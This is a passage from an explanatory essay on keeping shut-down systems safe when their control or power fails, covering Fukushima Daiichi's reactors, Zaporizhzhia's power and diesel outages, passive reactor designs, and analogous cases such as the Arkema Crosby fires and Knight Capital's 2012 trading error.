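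The pressure eventually fell without any action by the operators, perhaps because a pipe or the vessel itself had failed. Fresh water first went into the reactor at about 04:00 on 12 March according to the Science Council of Japan, or 05:46 according to the National Research Council. By then the fuel was badly damaged. Its hot zirconium cladding had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor building at 15:36 that day.

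The centre's staff made the opposite mistake about Unit 2. They feared that it had lost its cooling and concentrated on it during the first evening, although its pump was running. They realised their mistake only after workers took a water-level reading inside the reactor building at about 22:00 and found 3.4 metres of water above the fuel.

### Unit 2: a pump that nobody could control

An RCIC pump replaces the water that decay heat boils away. Steam from the reactor drives a small turbine, which turns the pump. The system therefore needs no alternating current, but its valves and controls run on direct current. The used steam goes into the suppression pool, a large body of water in the containment, so its heat stays in the plant.

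Unit 2's pump had run twice since the earthquake, stopping automatically each time because the reactor had enough water. Operators restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the blackout. They probably could not have restarted it afterwards without direct current.

The pump's isolation valves then stayed open, for disputed reasons. The Science Council of Japan attributes this to a fail-as-is design. The National Research Council thinks the flood cut power to the valves before the isolation logic could close them. If the National Research Council is right, Unit 2 avoided Unit 1's fate because its panels happened to flood in a different order.

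The pump ran for about 70 hours, and nobody could adjust it. The heat had no working route to the sea, so the suppression pool grew hotter and its pressure rose. The Science Council explains that this left too little pressure difference between the reactor and the pool to drive the pump's turbine. The pump stopped cooling the reactor early in the afternoon of 14 March.

By then the staff should have had a replacement for the pump ready. Their fire engines could pump at no more than about 1 MPa, and the reactor was above 7 MPa. Lowering its pressure meant releasing steam into a pool that was already hot, which made it important to vent the containment. But an explosion at Unit 3 that morning had shut the vent valve and damaged the line for injecting seawater.

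Workers managed to open a relief valve at around 18:00. Much of the reactor's remaining water escaped as steam, uncovering the core. Seawater injection started about an hour later, but the fire engines soon ran out of fuel and stopped for more than half an hour. The National Research Council concluded that only a few hours separated success from failure. Seventy hours of cooling had not been enough, partly because the same people were dealing with two other reactors.

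### Unit 3: batteries and a protective trip

Unit 3's batteries and main direct-current panels escaped the flood, so its operators could still read the water level and control the RCIC pump, which they restarted at 16:03. The batteries were meant to last four hours. To make them last longer, the operators disconnected lights, clocks and duplicate instruments. They also sent some of the pump's water back to its storage tank, because overfilling the reactor would have stopped the pump and every restart used battery power.

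The pump ran for nearly 20 hours, until 11:36 on 12 March. TEPCO's *The cause of RCIC shutdown in Unit 3* concludes that the batteries probably did not cause the shutdown. A protective trip was set to stop the turbine if the pressure of its exhaust steam reached 0.29 MPa above atmospheric pressure. The last reading, 11 minutes before the pump stopped, was 0.25 MPa. TEPCO estimates from the pressure in the suppression chamber that the exhaust pressure then reached about 0.31 MPa. Nobody recorded the exhaust pressure at the moment of the trip, but a pressure above the limit would also explain why the pump stopped again as soon as operators restarted it.

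If TEPCO is right, Unit 3 had a milder version of Unit 1's problem, because the trip protected a turbine by stopping the only pump cooling the reactor. TEPCO points out that exceeding the limit would not have damaged the equipment immediately. It was later developing a procedure for bypassing the trip during a blackout at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

After the RCIC pump stopped, the water level fell until the HPCI pump started automatically at 12:35. The HPCI pump has about seven times the RCIC pump's capacity and is intended for accidents in which the reactor is leaking. Its turbine used so much steam that the reactor's pressure dropped below the turbine's working range. At 20:36 the water-level gauge lost power. At 02:42 on 13 March the operators shut the pump down because they feared vibration would wreck the turbine and release radioactive steam. They planned to open the relief valves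 and inject water with a diesel fire pump instead.

The relief valves did not open, perhaps because the batteries were too weak or the reactor's pressure was too low. The HPCI pump did not restart either. By about 04:30 the reactor's pressure was back at 7 MPa, but the fire pump could reach only about 0.6 MPa. Workers spent almost two hours taking batteries out of their own cars and another hour connecting them. No water entered the reactor until 09:25, after the pressure had suddenly dropped.

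The National Research Council faults the operators for stopping the HPCI pump before they had a working replacement. TEPCO defended the decision to the Science Council of Japan by saying that the pump was delivering almost no water by then. A failing pump may need replacing quickly, but switching it off first removed any chance of returning to it if the replacement did not work. The emergency response centre was also so noisy that someone misheard the Japanese word for "manually" as "automatically", and the site superintendent at first believed that the pump had stopped by itself, which would have been normal.

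### Where some power survived

Units 5 and 6 still had fuel in their reactors, and both lost their seawater pumps. Unit 6 kept its air-cooled generator, which stood above the flood. Unit 5 lost all its alternating current, but by about 05:00 on 12 March workers had connected it to Unit 6's generator with a cable prepared for such an emergency. This restored the instruments and made power available for a pump that could add water. Workers also had to force open a nitrogen line to release the pressure in Unit 5's reactor. Both units reached cold shutdown on 20 March with their fuel undamaged.

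This comparison overstates the value of the generator because Unit 5 had been shut down before the earthquake and produced less decay heat than Units 1 to 3. The Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 km to the south, is a fairer comparison because all four of its reactors were running when the earthquake struck. The tsunami disabled most of their seawater cooling, but one off-site power line and most of the electrical panels still worked. Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, reports that staff could monitor the reactors, lower their pressure and inject water while repairs continued. They restored normal cooling after three days, and Okamoto concludes that having power gained them about that much time.

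The size of the tsunami complicates the comparison. The American Nuclear Society attributes Daini's survival partly to the tsunami being smaller than the plant was designed for, whereas Okamoto reports that it exceeded the design level. On either account, it did far less damage than at Daiichi, so workers had a more accessible site as well as electricity. Still, the fuel in Daini's reactors survived days without the normal route for moving heat to the sea.

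### Station blackout rules before and after 2011

From 1977, Japanese guidelines required reactors to stay cooled through a "short" loss of all alternating current. Regulators took this to mean 30 minutes or less. Fukushima Daiichi met the requirement easily, because its condensers and steam-driven pumps could run for hours. Longer blackouts fell outside the design basis, the set of events that a plant must be built to withstand. TEPCO had no manuals or training for losing both alternating and direct current.

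The United States had gone further. A 1988 rule required each plant to show that it could cope with a blackout for a specified time, commonly four or eight hours. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC also ordered plants to prepare for severe damage from fires and explosions, with measures such as portable pumps. The Science Council of Japan says that the NRC told Japan's regulator about these measures in 2006 and 2008, and that the regulator did not pass this information on to the power companies.

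Measures against severe accidents were voluntary in Japan until July 2013, when new standards made them compulsory and required alternative power supplies, including mobile ones. The NRC issued an order in March 2012, and US plants must now be able to keep their fuel cool after losing all alternating current and their normal route for removing heat, even if every reactor on the site is affected. They may rely first on installed equipment and then on portable equipment stored at the site. After that, they must be able to bring in enough outside help to keep the fuel cool indefinitely.

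## What reactor cooling depends on, and designs that depend on less

The pumps that cool a shut-down reactor need electricity from the grid or from diesel generators. The generators need fuel, which trucks must bring over passable roads, and staff must be able to reach the site. In a war, both armies may also have to agree before a crew can repair a broken power line. The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has had trouble with all of these since 2022. Some newer reactors depend on less because their decay heat can escape without pumps, though some of them still need people to bring water eventually.

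### The supply chain at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces have controlled Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, since March 2022. All six reactors have been in cold shutdown since April 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 311*, but the plant still has to import electricity to remove decay heat from the reactors and their spent fuel pools. In September 2026 Ukraine's nuclear company, Energoatom, put the whole site's consumption at 11 MW (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). That is a small fraction of the 5,700 MW the plant could generate when all its reactors ran.

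Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant had ten off-site power lines, four at 750 kilovolts (kV) and six at 330 kV, according to the IAEA. Rostampour (2026) reports in *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* that by August 2026 only the 330 kV Ferosplavna-1 line still worked. Whenever that line fails, the plant depends on its emergency diesel generators.

A second line may be close to usable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, told reporters that crews had repaired the 750 kV Dniprovska line on 23 June 2026 and that switching it on required Ukraine's co-operation. In November the IAEA was still seeking an agreement to allow repairs to the line and its substation. The accounts differ on how much work remains, but according to both, the plant can't use the line until the two sides agree.

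Cooling also needs water. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in mid-2023 threatened the plant's main source, and workers dug 11 wells, which keep the plant's cooling ponds full, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025 the plant built a small dam to hold the water in one supply channel at about 14 metres. If the level fell by two metres, the channel's pumps would stop working.

Many of the plant's staff live in the nearby city of Enerhodar, which is also close to the fighting. On 25 August 2026, a drone injured two employees near the cooling pond. Losing a power line can also affect the staff's work. In 2024, managers suspended scheduled maintenance on safety equipment, apart from routine tests, when the plant had no backup power line for more than ten days.

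Repair times depend heavily on whether crews can reach the damage. Greenpeace (2026) reports that in July 2025 engineers restored a line under fire in less than four hours. Another line in the same district was out for 186 days, until a ceasefire allowed repairs in November 2025. Greenpeace attributes the damage in both cases to Russian shelling.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supplies that were supposed to be independent. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi caused one by flooding generators, switchgear and seawater pumps together.

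Suppose a plant has two power supplies, each with a 1% chance of being out of action when the plant needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a simple formula called the beta-factor model:

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here P is the chance that both supplies fail, p is the chance that a given one fails, and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, P is about 0.0011, or 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent supplies, even though nine-tenths of each supply's failures don't affect the other. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term, which represents shared causes, so adding more supplies of the same kind barely helps because a shared cause would disable them too.

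War is a shared cause of this kind. On 13 December 2025, widespread military activity disrupted Ukraine's grid, and Zaporizhzhia lost its main 750 kV line and its 330 kV backup together. The IAEA's *Update 333* records that the plant had no off-site power for more than two hours. Distant damage can also cut a site's power. In another attack, described in the IAEA's *Update 339*, Ukraine's power links with neighbouring countries disconnected, and lines inside Ukraine then failed in a cascade. A reactor at one plant shut down automatically, and the Chornobyl site lost all its off-site power and ran on diesel for about an hour.

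Diesel generators protect against many shared causes of failure because they don't need the grid, but at Zaporizhzhia they are independent of it only until their fuel runs low. In August 2026 military activity cut the last power line, while shelling of the access roads prevented deliveries of diesel, according to plant staff. Military activity had already delayed a delivery planned for May. A safety analysis that counts the line and the generators as two separate supplies would become too optimistic after the first few days of such an outage.

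### Twenty-eight losses of off-site power

By the IAEA's count, Zaporizhzhia lost all off-site power 28 times between the start of the war and November 2026. The losses have become much more frequent. Only ten occurred in the war's first three and a half years, while Rostampour counts 13 in the four months before mid-August 2026. The table lists some of the recent ones.

| Start of outage | Number in the IAEA's count | Duration | How it ended |
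|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | 9 | Under 4 hours | Engineers repaired the line |
| 23 September 2025 | 10 | About a month | Local ceasefire and repairs |
| 13 December 2025 | 12 | More than 2 hours | Power returned |
| 20 August 2026 | 26 | 18 days | Seventh local ceasefire and repairs |
| 8 November 2026 | 27 | Less than a day | Power returned |
| 25 November 2026 | 28 | 10 days | Ninth local ceasefire and repairs |

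The outage of August 2026 came closest to exhausting the diesel. On 28 August the plant reported about ten days of fuel on site, the regulatory minimum. Its off-site fuel depot had last received a delivery in March. IAEA staff watched trucks bring several dozen tonnes from two stores near the plant, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that a station blackout was possible within about ten days unless more fuel arrived or a power line was repaired (World Nuclear News, *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*).

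The IAEA then brokered a local ceasefire. After crews cleared mines, Ukrainian technicians spent three days repairing the line and finished on 7 September, ten days after the plant reported having ten days of fuel.

The loss of 8 November was much shorter, and the line was working again that evening. The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reports that the IAEA did not at first know where or why the line had disconnected, and that it estimated the plant had enough fuel to run a limited number of generators for about two weeks. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026) calls this the plant's 16th blackout of the year, but by the IAEA's numbering it was at most the 15th.

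On 25 November the plant lost the line again. Four generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two and turned off the site's heating to save diesel. On 1 December the plant reported receiving 100 tonnes of diesel, its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). A large generator produces roughly 4.5 megawatt-hours from a tonne of diesel, so 100 tonnes could supply the site's usual 11 MW for about 41 hours, or longer if staff switched equipment off. A ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December, and Energoatom reported that the line was connected at 17:46 that day, so the plant has off-site power again, but still from a single line.

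### Diesel endurance and grace time

The IAEA's "ten days" is how long the diesel would last. Grace time, as used here, starts only when the generators stop, because the plant can cool its fuel until then. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS (2026), estimates that an accident would take about another three weeks to develop after a complete loss of power, because enough water would first have to evaporate from the spent fuel pools to expose the fuel. In late August, the plant therefore had roughly a month before the fuel could start to overheat, if nobody restored power, delivered diesel or added water to the pools.

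ANVS attributes the long grace time to the reactors having been shut down for four years. An estimate from the Way–Wigner formula is consistent with this. It gives about 0.4 MW of decay heat four years after shutdown for a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW, which is typical of this type, assuming 900 days of prior operation. The formula overstates the heat at such long times, so the true figure may be nearer 0.2 MW. If the reactor's cooling system holds a round 300 tonnes of water, 0.2 to 0.4 MW warms it by roughly half a degree to one degree an hour.

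Staff made use of this slow warming in November. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes how they stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and left only the spent fuel pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. The coolant was still within its normal temperature limits but warming, so staff would have to restart the pumps from time to time. This saves diesel but slightly shortens the grace time, since a total loss of power would then start with warmer water. Earlier in the year the plant had lengthened its grace time by raising the water level in all six spent fuel pools.

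How long the diesel lasts also depends on what the plant runs. In July 2025 the plant reported 20 days of fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia relying on diesel generators after losing off-site power*. That autumn's outage lasted about a month, so the plant must have obtained more fuel or burned it more slowly than the estimate assumed. The November 2026 figure of "more than ten days" was for two generators. With four running at similar loads, the fuel would have lasted closer to five days.

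Both figures assume that nothing else goes wrong. A damaged pool could lose its water well before three weeks, and a switchgear fire could stop the cooling while the diesel tanks are full. Still, confusing the two figures would lead to bad decisions. Someone who thinks the fuel will melt when the diesel runs out may give up on repairs that could still be finished in time. Counting only the three weeks may lead someone to put off negotiating a ceasefire, even though the one in August took 18 days to produce a working line.

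### Two reactors that cooled without their pumps

Passive designs depend on less because they use processes that need no fuel or electricity, such as hot fluid rising, heat conducting through solids and water falling from a tank. In two cases, engineers tested this on working reactors by switching off the active cooling.

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor in Idaho whose core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which served as its coolant. On 3 April 1986 Argonne National Laboratory ran two tests, each starting from about full power (62.5 MW of heat). In both, the engineers prevented the automatic shutdown system from inserting the control rods.

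For the first test they switched off the main coolant pumps. As the flow slowed, the sodium leaving the core rose from about 470 °C to roughly 700 °C in about half a minute, still below its boiling point of about 880 °C. The heat made the core expand, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died down within about five minutes. The temperature fell, and natural circulation carried the decay heat into the pool.

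In the afternoon the engineers kept those pumps running but stopped the flow in the secondary sodium loop, which normally carries the heat away to make steam. The sodium entering the core gradually warmed, the core expanded, and the power fell again. The sodium leaving the core stayed near or below its usual temperature, and neither test damaged the fuel.

EBR-II's metal fuel helped because it conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Many reactors use oxide fuel, which is much hotter inside. As the power drops, this fuel cools and absorbs fewer neutrons, which partly counteracts the shutdown. The 1986 results are therefore good evidence for small sodium-cooled reactors with metal fuel and weaker evidence for other types.

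The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in China is a commercial-scale demonstration plant with two helium-cooled reactors, each designed for 250 MW of heat. Their fuel is tiny ceramic-coated particles embedded in graphite spheres the size of billiard balls. Zhang and colleagues reported two loss-of-cooling tests in the journal *Joule* in 2024. The tests, on 13 August and 1 September 2023, were run one on each reactor, and both started at 200 MW. Operators cut off the powered cooling, including the blowers that circulate the helium, and let the decay heat spread through the graphite to the reactor vessel and then to its surroundings. Both reactors cooled down without an emergency cooling system.

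The particles' coatings are designed to hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600 °C. The fuel balls in a pebble-bed reactor like this one move slowly down through the core, so engineers can't fix thermometers among them and have to infer the hottest fuel temperature from measurements in the surrounding structures. The tests also started from 80% of the design power, which made them somewhat easier. A leak that let the helium escape as well would be a harder case, because the gas helps spread the heat.

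### Why size and power density matter

The HTR-PM can cool itself partly because its core produces little heat for its size. The core is about 3 metres across and 11 metres high, so at 250 MW it produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, compared with about 100 MW per cubic metre in a large pressurised-water reactor.

A simple calculation shows how this limits passive cooling. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly and loses it only through its sides, the centre is hotter than the edge by

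ΔT = P / (4πkL)

where P is the decay heat in watts, L is the cylinder's length and k is its thermal conductivity. For the HTR-PM one day after shutdown, P is about 0.5% of 250 MW, or 1.26 MW. If k is 15 watts per metre per degree, a plausible round number for hot graphite balls, the centre is about 610 °C hotter than the edge. The fuel can withstand that. This is a steady-state estimate. In reality the graphite also takes a long time to warm up, which gives the decay heat time to fall.

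The cylinder's width doesn't appear in the formula. Making the core wider at the same total power spreads out the heat but also gives it further to travel, and the two effects cancel. So more power requires a longer core or hotter fuel, which is why the HTR-PM has two smaller reactors driving one turbine instead of one large reactor.

The same calculation for a large water-cooled reactor, with a thermal power of 3,400 MW and a core just over 4 metres high, gives a centre more than 20,000 °C hotter than the edge. The fuel would melt long before conduction could remove the heat, so a reactor of that size needs a flowing coolant, which a passive version has to move without pumps.

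### The AP1000's 72 hours

The American company Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a reactor of about that size, to stay cool without alternating current or operator action for 72 hours after an accident.

1. Hot water rises from the reactor, passes through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment, cools and sinks back to the core.
2. The water in the tank heats up and eventually boils.
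3. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment, and most of the water runs back to the tank.
4. On the outside of the steel, water runs down from another tank on the roof and evaporates, while a natural draught of air carries the vapour away.

A 3,400 MW reactor gives off enough heat in the first 72 hours after shutdown to warm and evaporate about 1,700 tonnes of water, according to the Way–Wigner formula and again assuming 900 days of operation. The roof tank holds roughly 2,800 tonnes, which leaves a margin for water that runs off without evaporating. After 72 hours the fuel is still producing about 12.6 MW, enough to evaporate about 17 tonnes an hour, and somebody has to refill the tank. The plant has small diesel generators, pumps and spare water to do this for about four more days, after which it needs supplies from outside.

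From the fourth day, the AP1000 depends on pumps, diesel, staff and eventually roads, as Zaporizhzhia does. But the loads are much smaller, and the people responsible have three days to prepare.

How long a reactor can go without power also depends on the age of its fuel. Zaporizhzhia's reactors are conventional ones that need pumps, yet ANVS estimates that the plant could last about three weeks without power. A conventional reactor that had just been running at full power would have only hours. The AP1000's 72 hours cover the period straight after shutdown, when decay heat is highest, and its fuel would not overheat as soon as that period ended.

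### What "passive" leaves out

Most passive systems depend on at least one valve moving. In the AP1000, valves must open before water can flow through the heat exchanger or down from the roof. Some open by themselves if they lose power or compressed air, and others need a signal and a battery, as in the IAEA's category D. A system that needs no power to run can still fail to start, as with the isolation condensers at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1.

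Natural circulation is also weak. Suppose the hot water in a loop is 50 kilograms per cubic metre less dense than the cold water, and the loop is 10 metres high. The difference in weight drives the flow with a pressure of about 4.9 kilopascals, or 5% of atmospheric pressure. A large reactor coolant pump can supply more than a hundred times as much. A pump might push water through a partial blockage or a pocket of gas that would stop natural circulation, so engineers need to test passive systems in conditions close to a real accident, as well as checking that the valves open.

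Dry casks cool spent fuel without power or moving parts. Zaporizhzhia has had a dry store since 2001. It now holds 173 ventilated containers, with room for 380, and losing off-site power does not affect their cooling. On 26 August 2026, during the long outage, a drone exploded at the site of the store. The plant reported no significant damage.

Although the cooling is passive, this arrangement still needs some supervision. Staff have to keep the air vents clear and check the containers for damage. According to the plant, the store is designed to last 50 years. The fuel will remain radioactive for far longer, so an institution will still have to exist then to repair or replace the containers.

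Moving the rest of Zaporizhzhia's fuel into dry casks would remove most of the plant's dependence on pumps and diesel. Operators usually let fuel cool for about five years before moving it to casks, and the fuel in the reactors will soon have cooled that long. But loading a cask requires cranes, trained staff and reliable electricity, and the fuel would be more exposed to an attack during the move than it is under water. The plant would need a long period of calm to do this safely, and in 2026 even repairing a power line required negotiated ceasefires.

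## Other systems that still need control after they stop

A shut-down reactor needs less cooling as time passes because its decay heat fades. By contrast, the need for ventilation stays constant in a patient who cannot breathe unaided. An aircraft needs active control only until it lands, because a parked aircraft is in a passive safe state. An unstable system needs more correction the longer its control is interrupted. These differences determine whether people can wait for a hazard to fade, have to bring the system to a passive state, or must keep the function going indefinitely.

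### An aircraft has to reach the ground

An aircraft whose engines stop producing thrust in flight still needs control until it lands. On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with a fuel leak lost power in both engines about 10,500 metres above the Atlantic. The crew glided for 19 minutes and landed in the Azores. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese less than 1,000 metres above New York and lost nearly all its thrust. The crew landed in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone on both aircraft survived.

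Height gave both crews time only because they could still steer. The A330 had a small turbine that drops into the airstream when the engines fail and powers the essential controls. An airliner that loses thrust at cruising height has roughly 20 minutes before it reaches the ground, but it may have much less if it also loses control, depending on how steadily it was flying at that moment.

Even an undamaged aircraft can't stay in its maintained safe state for long, because it runs out of fuel. An order to stop flying therefore has to allow for a landing. Perez describes how the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. The order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing.

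### A patient on a ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough unaided. If the ventilator stops, the patient lives on the oxygen already in the body. An adult at rest uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and the lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas after a normal breath out. If the patient was breathing ordinary air, about 14% of that gas, or 350 millilitres, is oxygen, which lasts less than a minute and a half. After several minutes on pure oxygen, the lungs hold about 2.2 litres of oxygen, enough for nearly nine minutes. Very ill patients often have less time, because their lungs hold less gas and their bodies use more oxygen.

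These figures leave out the oxygen in the blood and the few minutes that the brain can survive without any. Even with both included, the grace time is only minutes, so hospitals keep a backup at the bedside. Many ventilators have an internal battery, and a nurse can inflate the lungs by squeezing a bag.

The need for ventilation does not fall with time unless the patient is recovering, and long periods on a ventilator can weaken the diaphragm. The passive state, in which no machine or carer has to act, is unaided breathing. Doctors test for it by reducing ventilator support for perhaps half an hour to two hours while staff watch, ready to restore it.

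### Refrigerated peroxides at Arkema

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to start the reactions that form plastics. Peroxides decompose slowly even when cold, giving off heat, and they decompose faster as they warm. Above a threshold called the self-accelerating decomposition temperature, the peroxides in a container produce heat faster than the container can lose it, so they keep getting hotter and may catch fire.

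The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigated the 2017 fires at Arkema's Crosby plant. According to its report, *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), the plant stored 11 products that needed refrigeration, with thresholds between −5 and 45 °C. Arkema kept them in seven warehouses at −29 to −18 °C.

Arkema halted production on 25 August as Hurricane Harvey approached, but the peroxides in the warehouses needed as much cooling as before. In its 2013 hazard analysis, the company had planned to use emergency generators, liquid nitrogen or other cold storage, including refrigerated trailers, if the power failed. The flood, more than 1.5 metres deep in places, made all of these backups fail, a common-cause failure like the one the tsunami caused at Fukushima Daiichi.

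The main transformers failed at about 02:00 on 28 August. Around three hours later the crew shut down the last generator serving the warehouses, before the water reached it. Water had already covered the nitrogen pipes, including an extension that a supervisor had added the day before. By midnight the 12-person crew had moved about 10,500 containers into nine trailers, carrying the last 2,160 by hand. Six trailers stood on higher ground, but the other three were stuck in the flood because water had disabled the trucks that moved them.

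The grace time depended on where the peroxides were stored. Arkema had estimated that a warehouse would take more than four hours without power to reach the threshold. Its crisis team estimated a few days for the trailers, which proved about right. Cooling in the three flooded trailers had probably failed by the morning of 29 August. Police officers drove through white smoke near the plant just before midnight on 30 August, and one trailer burned that night. The other two burned at about 17:00 on 1 September.

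The loss of monitoring made the accident worse. After police reported smoke, officials checked temperature readings from the trailers, saw no spike and reopened the highway. But three trailers were sending no readings, and the peroxides were probably decomposing in one of those. Sensors in the other six measured only the temperature of the air inside, not of the peroxides. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes.

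The six trailers on higher ground were probably still cold, but nobody could safely go in to check, and more than 200 evacuated residents were waiting to go home. On 3 September emergency responders deliberately burned all six, which destroyed the peroxides and ended the need for refrigeration. Moving the peroxides before the storm would have avoided the flood, but they would still have needed to be kept cold. The CSB adds that finding enough drivers licensed to carry hazardous materials could have taken days or weeks.

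### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

At Crosby the danger came from finished products. A plant that loses power during production must also deal with hot equipment, pressurised vessels and half-finished reactions. In *Learning from incidents involving power supply failures* (2021), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 90 chemical incidents involving power failures. Cooling was the utility that failed most often, in 23 cases. In ten cases reactors lost both cooling and stirring.

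A half-finished reaction is dangerous because the unreacted material can still release heat. In an earlier bulletin, the JRC gives the typical example of cooling that fails when a batch of chemicals has reached its working temperature. Suppose the batch is at 80 °C and can still release 250 kilojoules per kilogram, and that warming a kilogram by one degree takes 2 kilojoules. Without cooling, the batch could heat up by 125 °C and reach 205 °C. That might boil the solvent, burst the vessel or start a second, more violent reaction. Switching off the heater doesn't help, because the heat is coming from the chemicals.

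Pressure can build dangerously when some equipment stops and the rest keeps running. *Chemical Accidents from Electric Power Outages* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2001) describes an accident at an alumina plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, that lost power in July 1999. All the pumps stopped, including those that moved material through the heat exchangers for cooling, but steam continued to heat the vessels. Solid deposits had blocked the pressure relief system, and several vessels exploded, injuring 29 workers. Cutting off the steam as soon as the flow stopped would have removed the source of the pressure, and the agency recommends considering an automatic interlock to do this.

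Sudden cooling can also break equipment. A steam-cracking furnace, which splits hydrocarbons at 500 to 1,100 °C, normally cools to 200 °C at 50 °C an hour, over about 13 hours. In July 2018 a site lost its main and backup power, which cut off the steam to its furnace. The abrupt stop broke the furnace tubes, which fell, and the hydrocarbons inside them apparently caught fire. Over two days the plant burned off 1,440 tonnes of hydrocarbons in its flares.

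For these reasons, operators shut a plant down in a set order. The details vary, but for a reaction that produces heat the order might be:

1. Stop adding reactants and shut off external heating.
2. Keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has finished or operators have stopped it chemically.
3. Send excess gas to a flare or a scrubber (a device that removes toxic gas) while the necessary steam and fans are still available.
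4. Cool hot equipment gradually.
5. Turn off the pumps, and then the control system.

The control system comes last because operators need it for every other step. The JRC recommends keeping it powered for at least the first 30 minutes after a power failure. The third step matters because gas treatment may need power too. In 1991 a chemical plant lost both its public and emergency power supplies, which stopped the fans that should have drawn chlorine into a scrubber. A safety system also closed the valve to the flare, and 120 kilograms of chlorine escaped at ground level.

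Fail-safe positions for individual devices can carry out only part of this sequence. The EPA's sample list for a power failure has the feed pump and mixer off, the steam valve closed, and the cooling-water and vent valves fully open. These settings are sensible, but an open cooling valve is useless if the water pump has no power, and a stopped mixer may leave reactants in separate layers that may react all at once if someone restarts it later. The EPA therefore also advises plants to consider backup power, or pumps driven by steam or diesel, for any equipment essential to a safe shutdown.

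US law accounts for the need to shut down in sequence. According to Perez, a court that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger cannot exclude the people needed to stop the work safely. Federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown but give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order one.

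Restarting a stopped system can also be dangerous. After a power cut of more than seven hours at a US refrigeration plant, an operator cleared an alarm, which reset the control system in the middle of a defrosting cycle. The control system no longer registered that one cooling unit was full of hot, high-pressure ammonia gas, and it opened the valves to return the unit to normal cooling. The gas met cold liquid and condensed suddenly, causing a shock that ruptured the pipes and released 14.5 tons of ammonia. A controller that has stopped may therefore have to check the plant's condition before it acts, because its record of that condition may be out of date.

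The same accident also shows the danger of being too reluctant to stop. Employees tried to find and isolate the leak while the rest of the refrigeration system kept running, which fed more ammonia to the broken pipe. According to the JRC, pressing the emergency stop would have reduced the release.

### Knight Capital's open positions

A financial system can also leave something to manage after it stops. Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the software that sent orders to stock exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The US markets regulator, the SEC, explains the cause in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

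Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated the old program, so some customer orders restarted it. The program no longer had a working count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

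While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later. These positions could keep losing money with the software switched off. Financial control therefore had to continue. Somebody had to watch the prices, find enough money to support the positions, and close them by selling the unwanted shares and buying back those sold short.

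Knight's long and short positions partly offset each other. If every share price rose by 1%, Knight would gain $35 million on the shares it owned and lose $31.5 million on those it had sold short. But if the shares it owned fell by 1% and those it had sold short rose by 1%, it would lose $66.5 million. This was a real danger because Knight's own orders had moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, and those prices could move back once the orders stopped.

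City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that Knight had to unload the positions at a loss of over $460 million. The SEC gives the same total but does not separate losses during the 45 minutes from losses afterwards, so the cost of the open positions alone is unclear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Investors rescued it with $400 million within a week. Knight's grace time was therefore probably days, though it depended on prices and on how long lenders and trading partners would wait.

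A trading firm's passive state is having no open positions, and waiting does not close them. If daily price changes are independent, the typical change over four days is about twice that over one day, so an unmanaged position becomes riskier the longer the firm holds it. Disconnecting the router earlier would still have left far less to manage, because it was adding almost $150 million of positions a minute on average.

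### When an interruption makes the problem bigger

Some systems are unstable, which means that a small deviation makes itself larger. A broom balanced on a fingertip is a familiar example. The further it leans, the faster it falls. In the simplest model, the deviation x grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = ax, which gives

x(t) = x₀e^(at)

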